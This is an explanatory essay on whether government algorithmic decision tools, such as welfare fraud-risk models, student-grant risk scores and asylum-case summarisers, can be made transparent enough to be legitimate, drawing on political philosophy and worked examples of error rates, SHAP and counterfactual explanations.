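# Can government algorithmic decision tools be made transparent enough to be legitimate to the people they affect?

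## What are government decision tools, and what do citizens not see?

A government decision tool is software that a public body uses to make, recommend or prioritise decisions about people. Tax offices use these tools to choose which returns to inspect, welfare agencies use them to check claims, and immigration authorities use them to sort applications or summarise long files. Some of these tools are artificial intelligence (AI), but a short list of rules that awards points for age and address can serve much the same purpose. Affected citizens are the people a tool helps make decisions about, including residents and applicants without citizenship.

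Canada's federal government uses a similarly broad definition. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for federal departments, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes rules, regression, machine learning and generative AI, but excludes programs that involve no judgment, such as one that enforces a minimum age of 18 written into a regulation. However, whether a program involves judgment is a poor guide to whether it can cause harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe, ran on simple arithmetic. Even the simplest rule-checker should therefore count as a decision tool.

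### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools apply fixed rules. Legislators or officials write the conditions, such as income below a set amount and residence in the country, and the program checks each application against them. The same facts always give the same answer, and an applicant with a copy of the rules and enough time could work it out on paper.

To create a points score, officials choose a few characteristics, assign points to each and add them up. The total is a risk score, which estimates how likely a case is to involve a problem such as an error or fraud. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way to decide whose grants to check. The score used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues,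 2025). Students in vocational education, younger students and students living near their parents got higher scores.

Developers build a machine-learning model by feeding a program many past cases and their outcomes, rather than by choosing the points themselves. The program adjusts its internal weights until its estimates fit those outcomes, and it can then estimate a probability for a new case. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs such a model on requests for advances, which support people until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent and the training target as the outcomes of past advances. The model therefore reproduces what the department previously treated as fraud, which is close to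 actual fraud but not identical to it.

Language models work on text and may not produce a score. At the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, a language model condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the pilots saved 23 minutes per case with no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. However, specialists read every summary before the pilot's caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, which makes the finding on quality less reassuring.

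In live use, almost nobody does this filtering. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the campaign group Open Rights Group, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information responses. It reports that the Home Office gave the tool, which runs on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. It also reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July, and that the department does not tell claimants that AI summarises their case.

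Language models can also draft the decision itself. The public prosecution service of Buenos Aires has been exploring ChatGPT for this purpose, according to the OECD's review of government practice, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*. A single agency may well combine several kinds of tool, using fixed rules to test eligibility, a model to choose whom to check and a language model to summarise the case file.

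### Deciding and helping to decide

A decision is fully automated when software makes it alone. Any lesser use of software in a decision is assistance, or partial automation, which the Government of Canada defines broadly. It includes cases where software settles an intermediate question, where an officer reviews the system's decision, and where software only gives an officer a score, recommendation or summary during the process.

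Agencies often stress that a human makes the final decision. The Department for Work and Pensions states that its advances model involves "no automated decision making", since an official decides every request that the model refers. Yet according to the same record, some requests are "approved automatically", which suggests that officials review only those that the model or some other control flags. The model never refuses anyone, but it determines who is paid at once and who waits for an official to review their circumstances, which would be partial automation under Canada's guide.

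The wording of reporting rules also determines how much influence a tool must have before agencies flag it as serious, so a change in wording can remove a tool's flag even if the software stays the same. In 2024, US agencies had to flag AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes; in 2025, they had to flag only those that form "the principal basis" for them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept their status and 32 lost it, including a tool that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

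### One application, from form to letter

Suppose Ana loses her job and claims a means-tested benefit. The agency combines her answers on the form with records it already holds or can get from other offices, such as tax records, past claims and the address register. Ana can see her own answers, but probably not which other records the agency matched to her name or whether one of them is wrong. There will be a privacy notice somewhere. British claimants can read a general charter that mentions AI as one way the Department for Work and Pensions may process their data, according to the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances tool. They would not learn anything about their own claims from it.

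A model then turns Ana's file into a list of features, perhaps the number of times she has moved in two years and the time since her last job, and produces a risk score of 0.31. She sees neither the features nor the score.

The agency then sets a threshold, the score above which it treats a case differently. It chose 0.25 because it has enough staff to check about 100 of every 1,000 applications. Ana's application goes into the queue for checking, while an applicant who scores 0.24 gets his money that afternoon. Ana cannot see the threshold, or that it reflects the staffing budget as much as anything about her, or that with half the staff the agency might have paid her without a check.

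An official opens Ana's file and asks for three months of bank statements, which is the first thing she notices. Whether the official knows her score depends on the agency. At the DWP, the official gets no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in some randomly chosen requests so that officials do not presume guilt. These precautions are sensible, but they also leave officials unable to tell claimants why their cases were selected.

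If the agency refuses the claim, the letter Ana finally receives gives the decision, a reason drawn from the benefit rules (such as undeclared income) and the deadline for an appeal. The reason concerns her eligibility and does not explain why the agency checked her and not her neighbour. If the agency approves the claim, she may never learn that software singled her out, and will blame the delay on a slow office.

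In the British case, even an applicant who looked for information about the model would find little. The DWP has published the model's purpose, general type of input and safeguards, but it uses the law-enforcement exemption in freedom of information law to withhold the architecture, datasets and scale of use.

### Right and wrong flags

Ana's application was correct, so it is a false positive, an application that the tool flagged but should not have. A true positive is a flagged application that does contain an error. Suppose 70 of the agency's 1,000 applications contain errors, and the tool flags 100 applications, including 42 of those 70.

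| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 872 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The agency can fairly call this a good tool. Checking 100 applications at random would find about seven errors, while checking the 100 the tool flags finds 42, six times as many. The tool also leaves 94% of the correct applicants alone. It looks worse to the people it flags, because 58 of those 100 have done nothing wrong. Raising the threshold would normally spare some of them, but the tool would then miss more errors than the 28 it misses now.

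How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a group that really has the property the tool looks for. Here it is 7%. If the same tool were used where only 1% of applications contain errors, and it caught the same proportion of errors and wrongly flagged the same proportion of correct applications, it would flag about 68 out of 1,000, six of them rightly and 62 wrongly. The software would be no worse, but there would be fewer errors to find and more correct applications to flag by mistake.

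A single published measure of success may not show how often a tool is wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions says its advances model is about three times as effective as random selection. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, a tool three times as good as chance would be right in about six of every 100 flags; at 7%, it would be right in about 21. The department estimates fraud and error in advances at anywhere from nothing to £60 million out of £0.8 billion, so the actual share of correct flags is very uncertain. The department also counts a referral as correct if an official then refused payment, so a mistaken refusal counts as a success.

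The harm from a wrong flag also varies. For flagged requests that officials later approved, the DWP reports a median delay of one day. That is short, but half of these people waited at least that long for money meant to cover bills before their first benefit payment. Elsewhere the harm has been ruinous, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters.

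### How common the tools are

Nobody has a reliable count of government decision tools, but they are now common. Tax is the clearest case. According to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025), 9% of tax administrations reported using AI in 2016 and 69% in 2023, with another 24% introducing it.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 US federal uses of AI, up 105% from the year before. Brookings puts the rise at 69%, apparently because it starts from a higher 2024 figure (its percentages imply about 2,130), and attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting rules. Many of these uses are back-office work. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, and they omitted some of the required risk information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half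 its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

Of the 200 government uses of AI that the OECD reviewed, a quarter detect improper transactions or assess integrity risks, though the OECD warns that its sample does not represent governments as a whole. The review found long-standing use of rules-based systems, selective use of machine learning and limited use of generative AI. The finding on generative AI may already be out of date, since every British asylum caseworker now has access to a language model.

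All these figures probably undercount government decision tools, because they cover AI, and a points score like DUO's may not count as AI. Officials suggested to the OECD that older techniques are now so common that agencies no longer report them. Holstege and colleagues cite a warning from the chair of the Dutch data protection authority that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the executive branches of the Dutch government.

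Public awareness of these tools is low. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, run with the Alan Turing Institute. In that survey, 93% of respondents were familiar with driverless cars. Only 18% were familiar with AI in welfare assessments, the lowest figure for any use in the survey, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*. This figure may understate awareness, since some people may know that a computer checks their claim without thinking of it as AI. Still, *Automation scenarios* (2024), a study of attitudes in Estonia, Germany and Sweden, also notes that only a minority of citizens are aware of automated decisions in the public sector.

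### Why the state's case is different

Banks and insurers also score people, often with the same techniques, but a business that turns Ana away doesn't change her legal position as a government decision can. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". Such a decision binds her whether or not she agrees, and the state can enforce it.

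Ana also cannot take her claim to another welfare ministry, whereas a borrower refused by one bank can try another. A dominant credit-scoring firm is hard to avoid too, but with benefits, visas and taxes, people normally have no alternative.

A company may turn down a customer for almost any reason the law does not forbid, but a government official needs a legal power for each decision and must follow a fair procedure. Under Canadian principles, that procedure becomes more demanding as the stakes for the person rise. An agency must therefore show both that its tool is accurate and that it was entitled to use the tool on Ana in that way.

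Calling a government decision tool "legitimate" to the people it affects can mean that they regard its use as rightful, or that they have good reason to. Surveys can measure whether people regard the use of a tool as rightful, but they can't settle whether people have good reason to.

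## What would make a decision tool legitimate?

Legitimacy is the justified standing of a public body to make binding decisions about people. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is rightful. Social scientists often study the belief and call it "legitimacy", following the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that every system of authority depends on people believing in it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much writing on automated decisions does the same, which lets an agency count as legitimate just because the public approves of it.

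People can perceive a tool as legitimate when it isn't. Suppose the agency that checked Ana's benefit claim buys its model from a contractor and announces that the model was trained on ten million records. Most people who hear this approve. But the agency had no legal power to use half of those records, the contractor lets nobody test the model, and public approval doesn't fix either problem. Stone and Mittelstadt give reasons to expect such cases: people tend to see software as objective, they take large datasets as a good sign, and they stop questioning systems they deal with every day. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) also provide some survey evidence in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, where they found that Germans would give up transparency in policing and health tools for small gains in effectiveness.

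In the reverse case, people distrust a tool that is legitimate. Parliament sets an income limit after a public debate, the agency publishes the program that applies it, auditors test the program, and officials correct any wrong result within a week. Then a false rumour spreads that the program marks down people with foreign names, and half the claimants believe the system is rigged. The agency now has a serious problem, but it has as much right to apply the limit as before.

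Perceived legitimacy still matters. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that agencies need public support to keep using a tool, so public disapproval can push them to change or drop it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, goes further and treats public recognition as a goal for the law, because voluntary compliance depends on it. That is a reasonable goal for a regulator, but an agency could use good publicity to win public recognition for a bad tool.

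### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Researchers often divide legitimacy by its source. König, Felfeli and colleagues use a version in which input legitimacy comes from affected people having a say in a decision, throughput legitimacy from an acceptable process, and output legitimacy from good results. Ana's agency would gain input legitimacy if claimants helped decide what its model looks for, and throughput legitimacy if it applied the model consistently and people could see and challenge how it did so. The agency usually defends the model by saying that flagged claims contain far more errors than random ones, which concerns only output legitimacy.

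In *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) argue that algorithms challenge all three kinds of legitimacy, and that governments need institutional responses suited to the different threats. For example, a better model might improve the results without giving claimants more say.

König and Wenzelburger (2021) argue in *The legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector* that the usual proposals for fair and transparent algorithms miss a more basic problem. Prien summarises their argument in *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making* as being that an agency can obtain particular outcomes by changing a decision system's parameters in advance, which undermines the traditional basis of legitimacy in public administration.

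Ana's agency shows how this might work. When officials picked by hand which claims to check, the legislature set the aim and each official judged the files on her own desk. Nobody chose beforehand how the checks would be distributed across the population. With a model, the project team can run several versions on last year's claims, see that one flags mostly young renters and another mostly self-employed people, and pick one. The team, rather than the legislature or the official who opened Ana's file, has then made a policy choice about who bears the burden of checks.

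König and Wenzelburger would close the gap by involving stakeholders in decisions about whether to adopt a tool and how to design it, with support from a critical civil society, journalists and a public that knows something about algorithms. This would at least make the choice public. But twenty claimants in a workshop don't represent every claimant, and the agency usually chooses whom to invite, so such participation looks like a supplement to a decision by elected representatives but a poor replacement for one.

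### Who gave the tool its power?

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates what power is used for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to use it. He calls proper use "procedural legitimacy" and the right to use power "proper authority", while Stone and Mittelstadt reserve "legitimacy" for the right itself. All three authors agree that good aims and good methods do not give anyone the right to decide. In Stone and Mittelstadt's example, you are much better than a friend at managing the friend's money. Taking over would make the friend richer, but you would still have no right to do it.

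A welfare agency can argue that Parliament already gave it the power to check claims, and that a model is just a new way to use that power. Stone and Mittelstadt partly agree, since they assume that existing legitimate powers need no second authorisation. But they think an agency needs new authorisation when automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that previously belonged to the state, and it gave judges a kind of evidence they could not fully examine.

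It is hard to say how large a change has to be before it counts. A spreadsheet that sorts claims by date probably changes nothing that matters. But the Dutch student-finance agency's points score let one office single out vocational students across the whole country, a power no individual inspector had.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways of authorising such a power. Consent works badly because people often don't know that an agency is using a tool and can't get the same benefit elsewhere. Public reason, the requirement to justify power on grounds that no reasonable person would reject, can settle basic rights but not the details of a model. Reasonable people will disagree, for instance, about how many honest claimants an agency may delay to catch one more false claim. Democratic authorisation suits this disagreement better because it gives everyone equal influence over the choice.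 Stone and Mittelstadt admit that it does not guarantee a fair tool.

### The publicity argument

People cannot authorise a power they know nothing about, or check that an agency is staying within it. This leads to the main philosophical case for transparency, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Public power must rest on reasons that are open to the people subject to it.
2. Some decision tools supply no such reasons.
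3. Therefore, the use of those tools lacks legitimacy.

Abiri argues that a government decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authority cannot connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the affected people can follow. The philosopher John Danaher made a related argument in 2016 about "algocracy", his word for rule by algorithm. He worried that opaque systems would leave people unable to take part in public decisions or even understand them.

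Lazar supports the first premise with an example. A town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, tells only the people it picked, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. He can't prove that he is a constable, and you have no more reason to obey him than to obey any other passer-by. Lazar concludes that the town tried to create authority and failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

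The story shows that people must be able to find out who has authority, but not that the constable must explain why he picked on you. Vredenburgh (2022) makes the case for explanation in *The Right to Explanation*, starting from what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is people's ability to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their behaviour around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. She argues that an institution people cannot leave has fair and legitimate power over them only if they have these abilities. Her example is Washington, D.C., which fired teachers partly because of their scores from a complex, proprietary model. Nobody could tell the teachers why they had scored badly, so they could neither contest the score nor learn how to improve it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, add that giving people adequate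 reasons is part of respecting them as agents.

Lazar and Vredenburgh disagree about who should get the explanation. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, observed that the debate had focused on the people the decisions are about, and that some scholars objected to this. Lazar sides with the objectors. He thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, and need only be able to explain a system when someone asks. Vredenburgh thinks each affected person has her own claim to an explanation. If a parliamentary committee understood the benefits model perfectly but Ana had never heard of it, the agency might satisfy Lazar's requirement but would not satisfy Vredenburgh's.

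The second premise is true of fewer tools than people often assume. Lazar traces opacity to secrecy, to the number of parts in a modern system, and to machine-learning models whose patterns even experts cannot interpret. An agency can end secrecy by publishing how its tool works. The Dutch points score is simple enough that people can easily understand it once they know about it.

Another worry is the kind of reason the score supplies. A student who lived near his parents got a higher score because of a pattern the agency expected among other students, rather than anything he had done wrong. That would be a terrible reason to take away his grant. It is a weaker reason to check his address than a tip-off, but tax inspectors use similar reasoning when they look harder at businesses that take a lot of cash. The premise therefore applies most strongly where an unexplained score settles a person's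 entitlement, and less strongly where the score only decides whose file an official opens. Even then, a check can delay money that someone needs, as Ana found.

The conclusion also needs qualifying, because the reasons do not have to come from the software. Lazar says an agency can meet the publicity requirement without explaining how a complex model works technically. It must be able to explain which rules it applied, what data it used as evidence, whether it treats similar people alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result. It must also be able to show who made the important choices and where their authority came from. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an agency that can explain the rules and the data but not the model's internal weights loses only some of its legitimacy.

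### Are human officials any easier to understand?

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether critics hold algorithms to a double standard. Nobody can directly inspect an official's thinking either, and an official who refuses a claim may sincerely give one reason when the main cause was tiredness or prejudice. If power is illegitimate without a true account of what caused its decisions, then most government before computers was also illegitimate.

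Lazar replies that citizens never needed access to an official's private thoughts. An institution explains a decision by showing what procedure the official followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave, whether she treated like cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide. An agency can answer the same questions about a tool. This is a good reply, but critics of algorithms who accept it can't also demand a complete account of a neural network's inner workings. Vredenburgh readily accepts this limit. Her argument covers any opaque institution, and her opening example is Josef K., whom an ordinary human bureaucracy destroys in Kafka's *The Trial*.

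Officials still differ from software in that a tribunal can question them, and they may contradict themselves or change their minds. They also make different mistakes, so a claimant whom one official treats badly may do better with the next, whereas a national model repeats its mistake in every office. Lazar notes that a single instruction from Northpointe's chief executive to its engineers could affect detention decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. It therefore seems fair to ask more of a national model than of one official's judgement. The model should be compared with a national policy, which governments normally have to publish and defend.

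### Could accuracy be enough?

Given a choice between a treatment that doctors understand and one that works better for unknown reasons, a patient would probably take the second. Perhaps claimants should likewise prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes than officials, even if no one can explain how it works.

Lazar thinks medicine is a special case. Researchers can measure a treatment against a control group, and patients have grounds to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. Government tools often lack these features. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. The problem is milder in welfare, where an agency can check a random sample of claims for comparison. But an agency's own figures may be unreliable, since the Department for Work and Pensions counts even mistaken refusals as successes.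 An agency under pressure to save money also has somewhat different interests from Ana's.

Lazar also gives a more basic answer, that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge a rival school of political philosophy in which power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. On that view, a sufficiently accurate and fair tool could be legitimate without any special authorisation. This is an old disagreement about democracy, and facts about software won't settle it. But in practice it affects transparency less than it seems to, because even if accuracy is what makes a tool legitimate, somebody other than the agency must be able to measure that accuracy, including for the groups the tool is most likely to misjudge.

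### Is there a right to an explanation?

Some philosophers accept that governments should use these tools responsibly but deny that people have a general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to an explanation of a particular decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level account of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people really want. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social science.

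Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar position from the philosophy of explanation. She argues that the explanations people want from automated systems are difficult and perhaps impossible to extract, so it would be better to judge the systems by their outcomes.

Vredenburgh replies that bare evidence is of little use to most people. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position would not have known the score was suspicious, because nobody had told them what the test was for or why an employer should care about the result.

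She also argues that an explanation can be useful without being detailed or expensive. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A worker who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Anyone with irregular work who knows the method can see the mistake without seeing the code or a report on their own case.

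Robodebt is an easy example because one bad rule produced the errors. A model with hundreds of features may have no such rule. Karlan and Kugelberg are also right that other safeguards can make an explanation unnecessary. If Ana appeals a refusal and a tribunal reviews her bank statements for itself, she can win without ever learning her risk score. But an appeal against a refusal doesn't address the check itself. If the agency attached another person's address history to her name, the model may flag her every year, and each official will clear her without noticing why she keeps being flagged. An explanation might be the only way for her to find that mistake. The case for a general right to an explanation depends heavily on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

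### Justification and cover stories

An explanation describes how a tool or decision reached its result, while a justification gives the reasons why the result, or the use of the tool, is lawful and right. For example, "The model flagged you because you moved three times in two years" is an explanation, while "The law allows us to check claims before we pay them, and checks protect public money" is a justification. An agency can give either without the other.

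There is a case for giving citizens justifications and leaving most of the process closed. Few people can use source code, training data and the minutes of forty project meetings, and the one important page may get lost among them. Officials who know the public is watching may avoid asking basic questions or admitting that they have changed their minds. A short statement of the decision, the grounds for it and the person responsible would let most people form a view and complain to the right office. Abiri recommends something similar when an agency cannot explain each result. The agency would publish stable principles on what a system is for and what it will not do, send a plain letter of reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

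An agency's stated justification may hide its real reason. For example, it might adopt a model to cut staff, announce that the aim is fairer treatment, and write sensible letters on that basis. Lazar similarly objects that justification alone can show that a decision was acceptable without showing how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. People most need an explanation when a decision was wrong.

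Having to give reasons does impose some discipline on an agency. If it has publicly promised fairer treatment, journalists and courts can hold it to that promise. But to do that, they must be able to compare the promise with the results, so a justification is worth little unless someone independent can see the evidence behind it.

Simplified explanations carry the same risk. Vredenburgh suggests that an agency could keep a complex model for its decisions and use a simpler set of rules to explain them, after testing that the two agree. Suppose they agree on 950 of the 1,000 applications to Ana's agency. The model flagged only 100 people, so in the worst case all 50 mismatches are among them, and half of the flagged applicants get an explanation that doesn't account for their flags.

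Agencies also say that openness would help people cheat. Lazar grants that this can justify keeping details from people under investigation, and proposes that agencies explain such systems to elected representatives in a secure setting. This preserves public oversight, but Ana would have to rely on the representatives' judgment of the system.

### What "transparent enough" demands

An outsider could check whether an agency meets each of the following demands:

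- People can know that the agency used a tool. Pick a recent case and see whether the person could find this out from the letter or a public notice.
- People get reasons tied to the law. Read a sample of letters and see whether each one links a named rule to facts about the case.
- People can show an error. Put a wrong address into a test file and see whether the person concerned could discover it, prove it and get the result changed.
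- Outsiders can check effects on groups. See whether a researcher or auditor independent of the agency can compare false positives across groups.
- The public has authorised the tool's aims. Look for a law or a recorded decision by an accountable body that states what the tool is for and how its burdens may fall.

The views above give these demands different weight. They differ most over what the agency owes to the affected person herself.

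| Demand | Democratic duty (Lazar) | Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Public recognition (Abiri) | Outcomes (Taylor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing a tool was used | Yes, for the public as a whole | Yes, for each affected person | Yes, through published principles | Only if it improves results |
| Reasons tied to the law | Available on request, mainly for the system | Yes, the rule and the main reasons for it | Yes, by letter when the stakes are high | Not for their own sake |
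| Showing an error | Yes, by the person or by representatives | Yes, this is central | Yes, through a second look | Only if it improves results |
| Checking effects on groups | Yes, to see that like cases get like treatment | Useful, but no substitute for reasons | Yes, with access for reviewers | Yes, this is central |
| Public authorisation of aims | Yes, traceable to the voters | A say in the rules | Yes, in a forum the public recognises | Not for its own sake |

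## How much about a tool can be disclosed and explained?

Those demands call for different information. Ana must learn that a tool scored her before she can ask about it, while an auditor comparing false positives across groups needs results for thousands of applicants. An agency can disclose information about a tool at several levels of detail, from the fact that it exists to the reasons for one person's result.

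| What the agency discloses | Who could use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| That the tool exists | Affected citizens, journalists | Asking questions and requesting records |
| Its purpose and legal basis | Legislators, lawyers, courts | Checking that the agency has the power to use it |
| Its rules or code | Programmers, auditors | Finding mistakes such as Robodebt's averaging of income |
| Its training data | Statisticians, auditors | Seeing whose past cases the model learned from, and who decided which were fraud |
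| Its error rates | Legislators, researchers, the public | Judging how well the tool works, and for whom |
| How officials use it | Tribunals, claimants' advisers | Seeing whether officials ever depart from the output |
| The reasons in one case | The affected citizen and her adviser | Correcting a fact, appealing, or doing something differently next time |

Other layers of a tool are often more useful to disclose than its code. Nobody could tell from the code of Ana's agency that 58 of every 100 people it flags have done nothing wrong, because that also depends on the applicants. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations can publish error rates without helping applicants to cheat or competitors to copy. They propose that if the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or run mostly in one direction, the law should presume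 that the organisation owes further disclosure unless it can justify the pattern. To produce these figures, the agency must also check a random sample of the people it didn't flag, so that it can count the cases it missed.

How officials use a tool is easy to overlook, but it can greatly affect a claimant's chances. Two offices might run the same model, with officials in one clearing most of the people it flags and officials in the other refusing nearly all of them.

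People also need to be able to use what is disclosed. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation just releases information, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. A 90-page technical report gives almost every claimant only nominal transparency, but it may be effective for a welfare charity that employs a statistician.

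### What makes a tool opaque?

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, most people's lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine-learning models that operate at a large scale.

Publishing a tool ends the secrecy around it, and that may be enough for one as simple as the Dutch student-finance score. But published code alone doesn't help a claimant who can't read it. She also needs a plain description of what the program does, or an adviser or journalist who can read the code for her.

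Some models are too complex even for experts to understand. Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring model out of 1,650 decision trees and two neural networks in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. A programmer could follow any one of those trees on paper, but the score depends on all of them at once. An agency with a model like this can publish its error rates, which don't require understanding how the model works. If the agency also wants to explain individual results, it must either switch to a simpler model or use a second program to explain the first.

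### One refusal, three kinds of model

Suppose the agency refuses to pay Ana until an official checks her claim. Her file shows three moves in the past two years, a declared income of €900 a month (the limit is €1,000), and a job that ended two months ago.

Under a points score, the agency gives two points for each move, three points for an income of €850 or more, and one point if the last job ended less than three months ago. It checks everyone with nine points or more. Ana has 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 points. She can do this sum herself and see what would change it. If the address register counted one of her moves twice, her total should be eight and the agency should have paid her at once.

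**An additive model.** Here the program learns a separate curve for each factor from past cases, and adds up the values:

score = 0.07 + f(moves) + g(income) + h(months since last job)

The 0.07 is the average applicant's score. Ana's three moves add 0.12, her income adds 0.09 and her recent job loss adds 0.03, which makes 0.31. The threshold is 0.25, so the agency checks her. The agency can also print the curves that show how much each factor adds. The curve for moves adds nothing for one move, 0.05 for two and 0.12 for three, so with two moves Ana would have scored 0.24 and the agency would have paid her. Real models of this type usually add the values on a different scale and then convert the total to a probability. This makes the arithmetic harder to follow, but the curves are just as easy to read. Amsterdam chose a model of this type for its welfare pilot.

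**A complex model with an explanation added afterwards.** This model also gives Ana 0.31, but it lets the factors interact, and nobody can read the interactions from its code. One common explanation method, SHAP, estimates how much each factor contributed. It fills in some facts from Ana's file, takes the rest from other applicants' files, and records the average score. Suppose her job loss turns out to make no difference, and the other two factors give these results:

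| Facts taken from Ana's file | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 |
| Her moves only | 0.11 |
| Her income only | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.31 |

How much Ana's moves contribute to her score depends on the order in which SHAP adds the factors. Her moves raise the score by 0.04 if they are added first and by 0.22 if they are added after her income, so SHAP reports the average, 0.13. For income the two figures are 0.02 and 0.20, and the average is 0.11. These averages give the correct total, since 0.07 + 0.13 + 0.11 = 0.31. But the model flagged Ana because of the combination, and neither factor alone would have brought her near the threshold. From the averages, she would probably conclude that each factor was moderately suspicious in itself.

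The agency could instead give her a counterfactual, which describes a change to the facts that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without describing the model's internal logic. To find one, a program alters Ana's file a little at a time until the score drops below 0.25. The agency might then tell her, "Had your income been €800, you would not have been flagged." It could equally tell her that two moves instead of three would have been enough.

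Both statements are true, but the one about moves is more useful to Ana because it would lead her to check her address records, where the mistake is. The one about income gives her nothing to correct, and might tempt a less honest person to declare €800 next time. If the agency sends only the statement about income, she may never find the mistake. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals for a similar reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes counterfactuals as the explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, and also the most useful to anyone who wants to game the model.

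### How reliable are after-the-fact explanations?

LIME, one of many alternatives to SHAP, makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on the same models. For a neural network trained on data about American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly reversed order for at least some defendants. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between methods. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, people either chose between methods by a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite, or did not know how to choose.

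A developer trying to fix a model wants the right explanation of its output, but an agency defending a refusal may prefer one that will survive an appeal. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable where the two sides have opposing interests, because whoever provides the explanation can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They also trained one model properly, to 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels, and found that the SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

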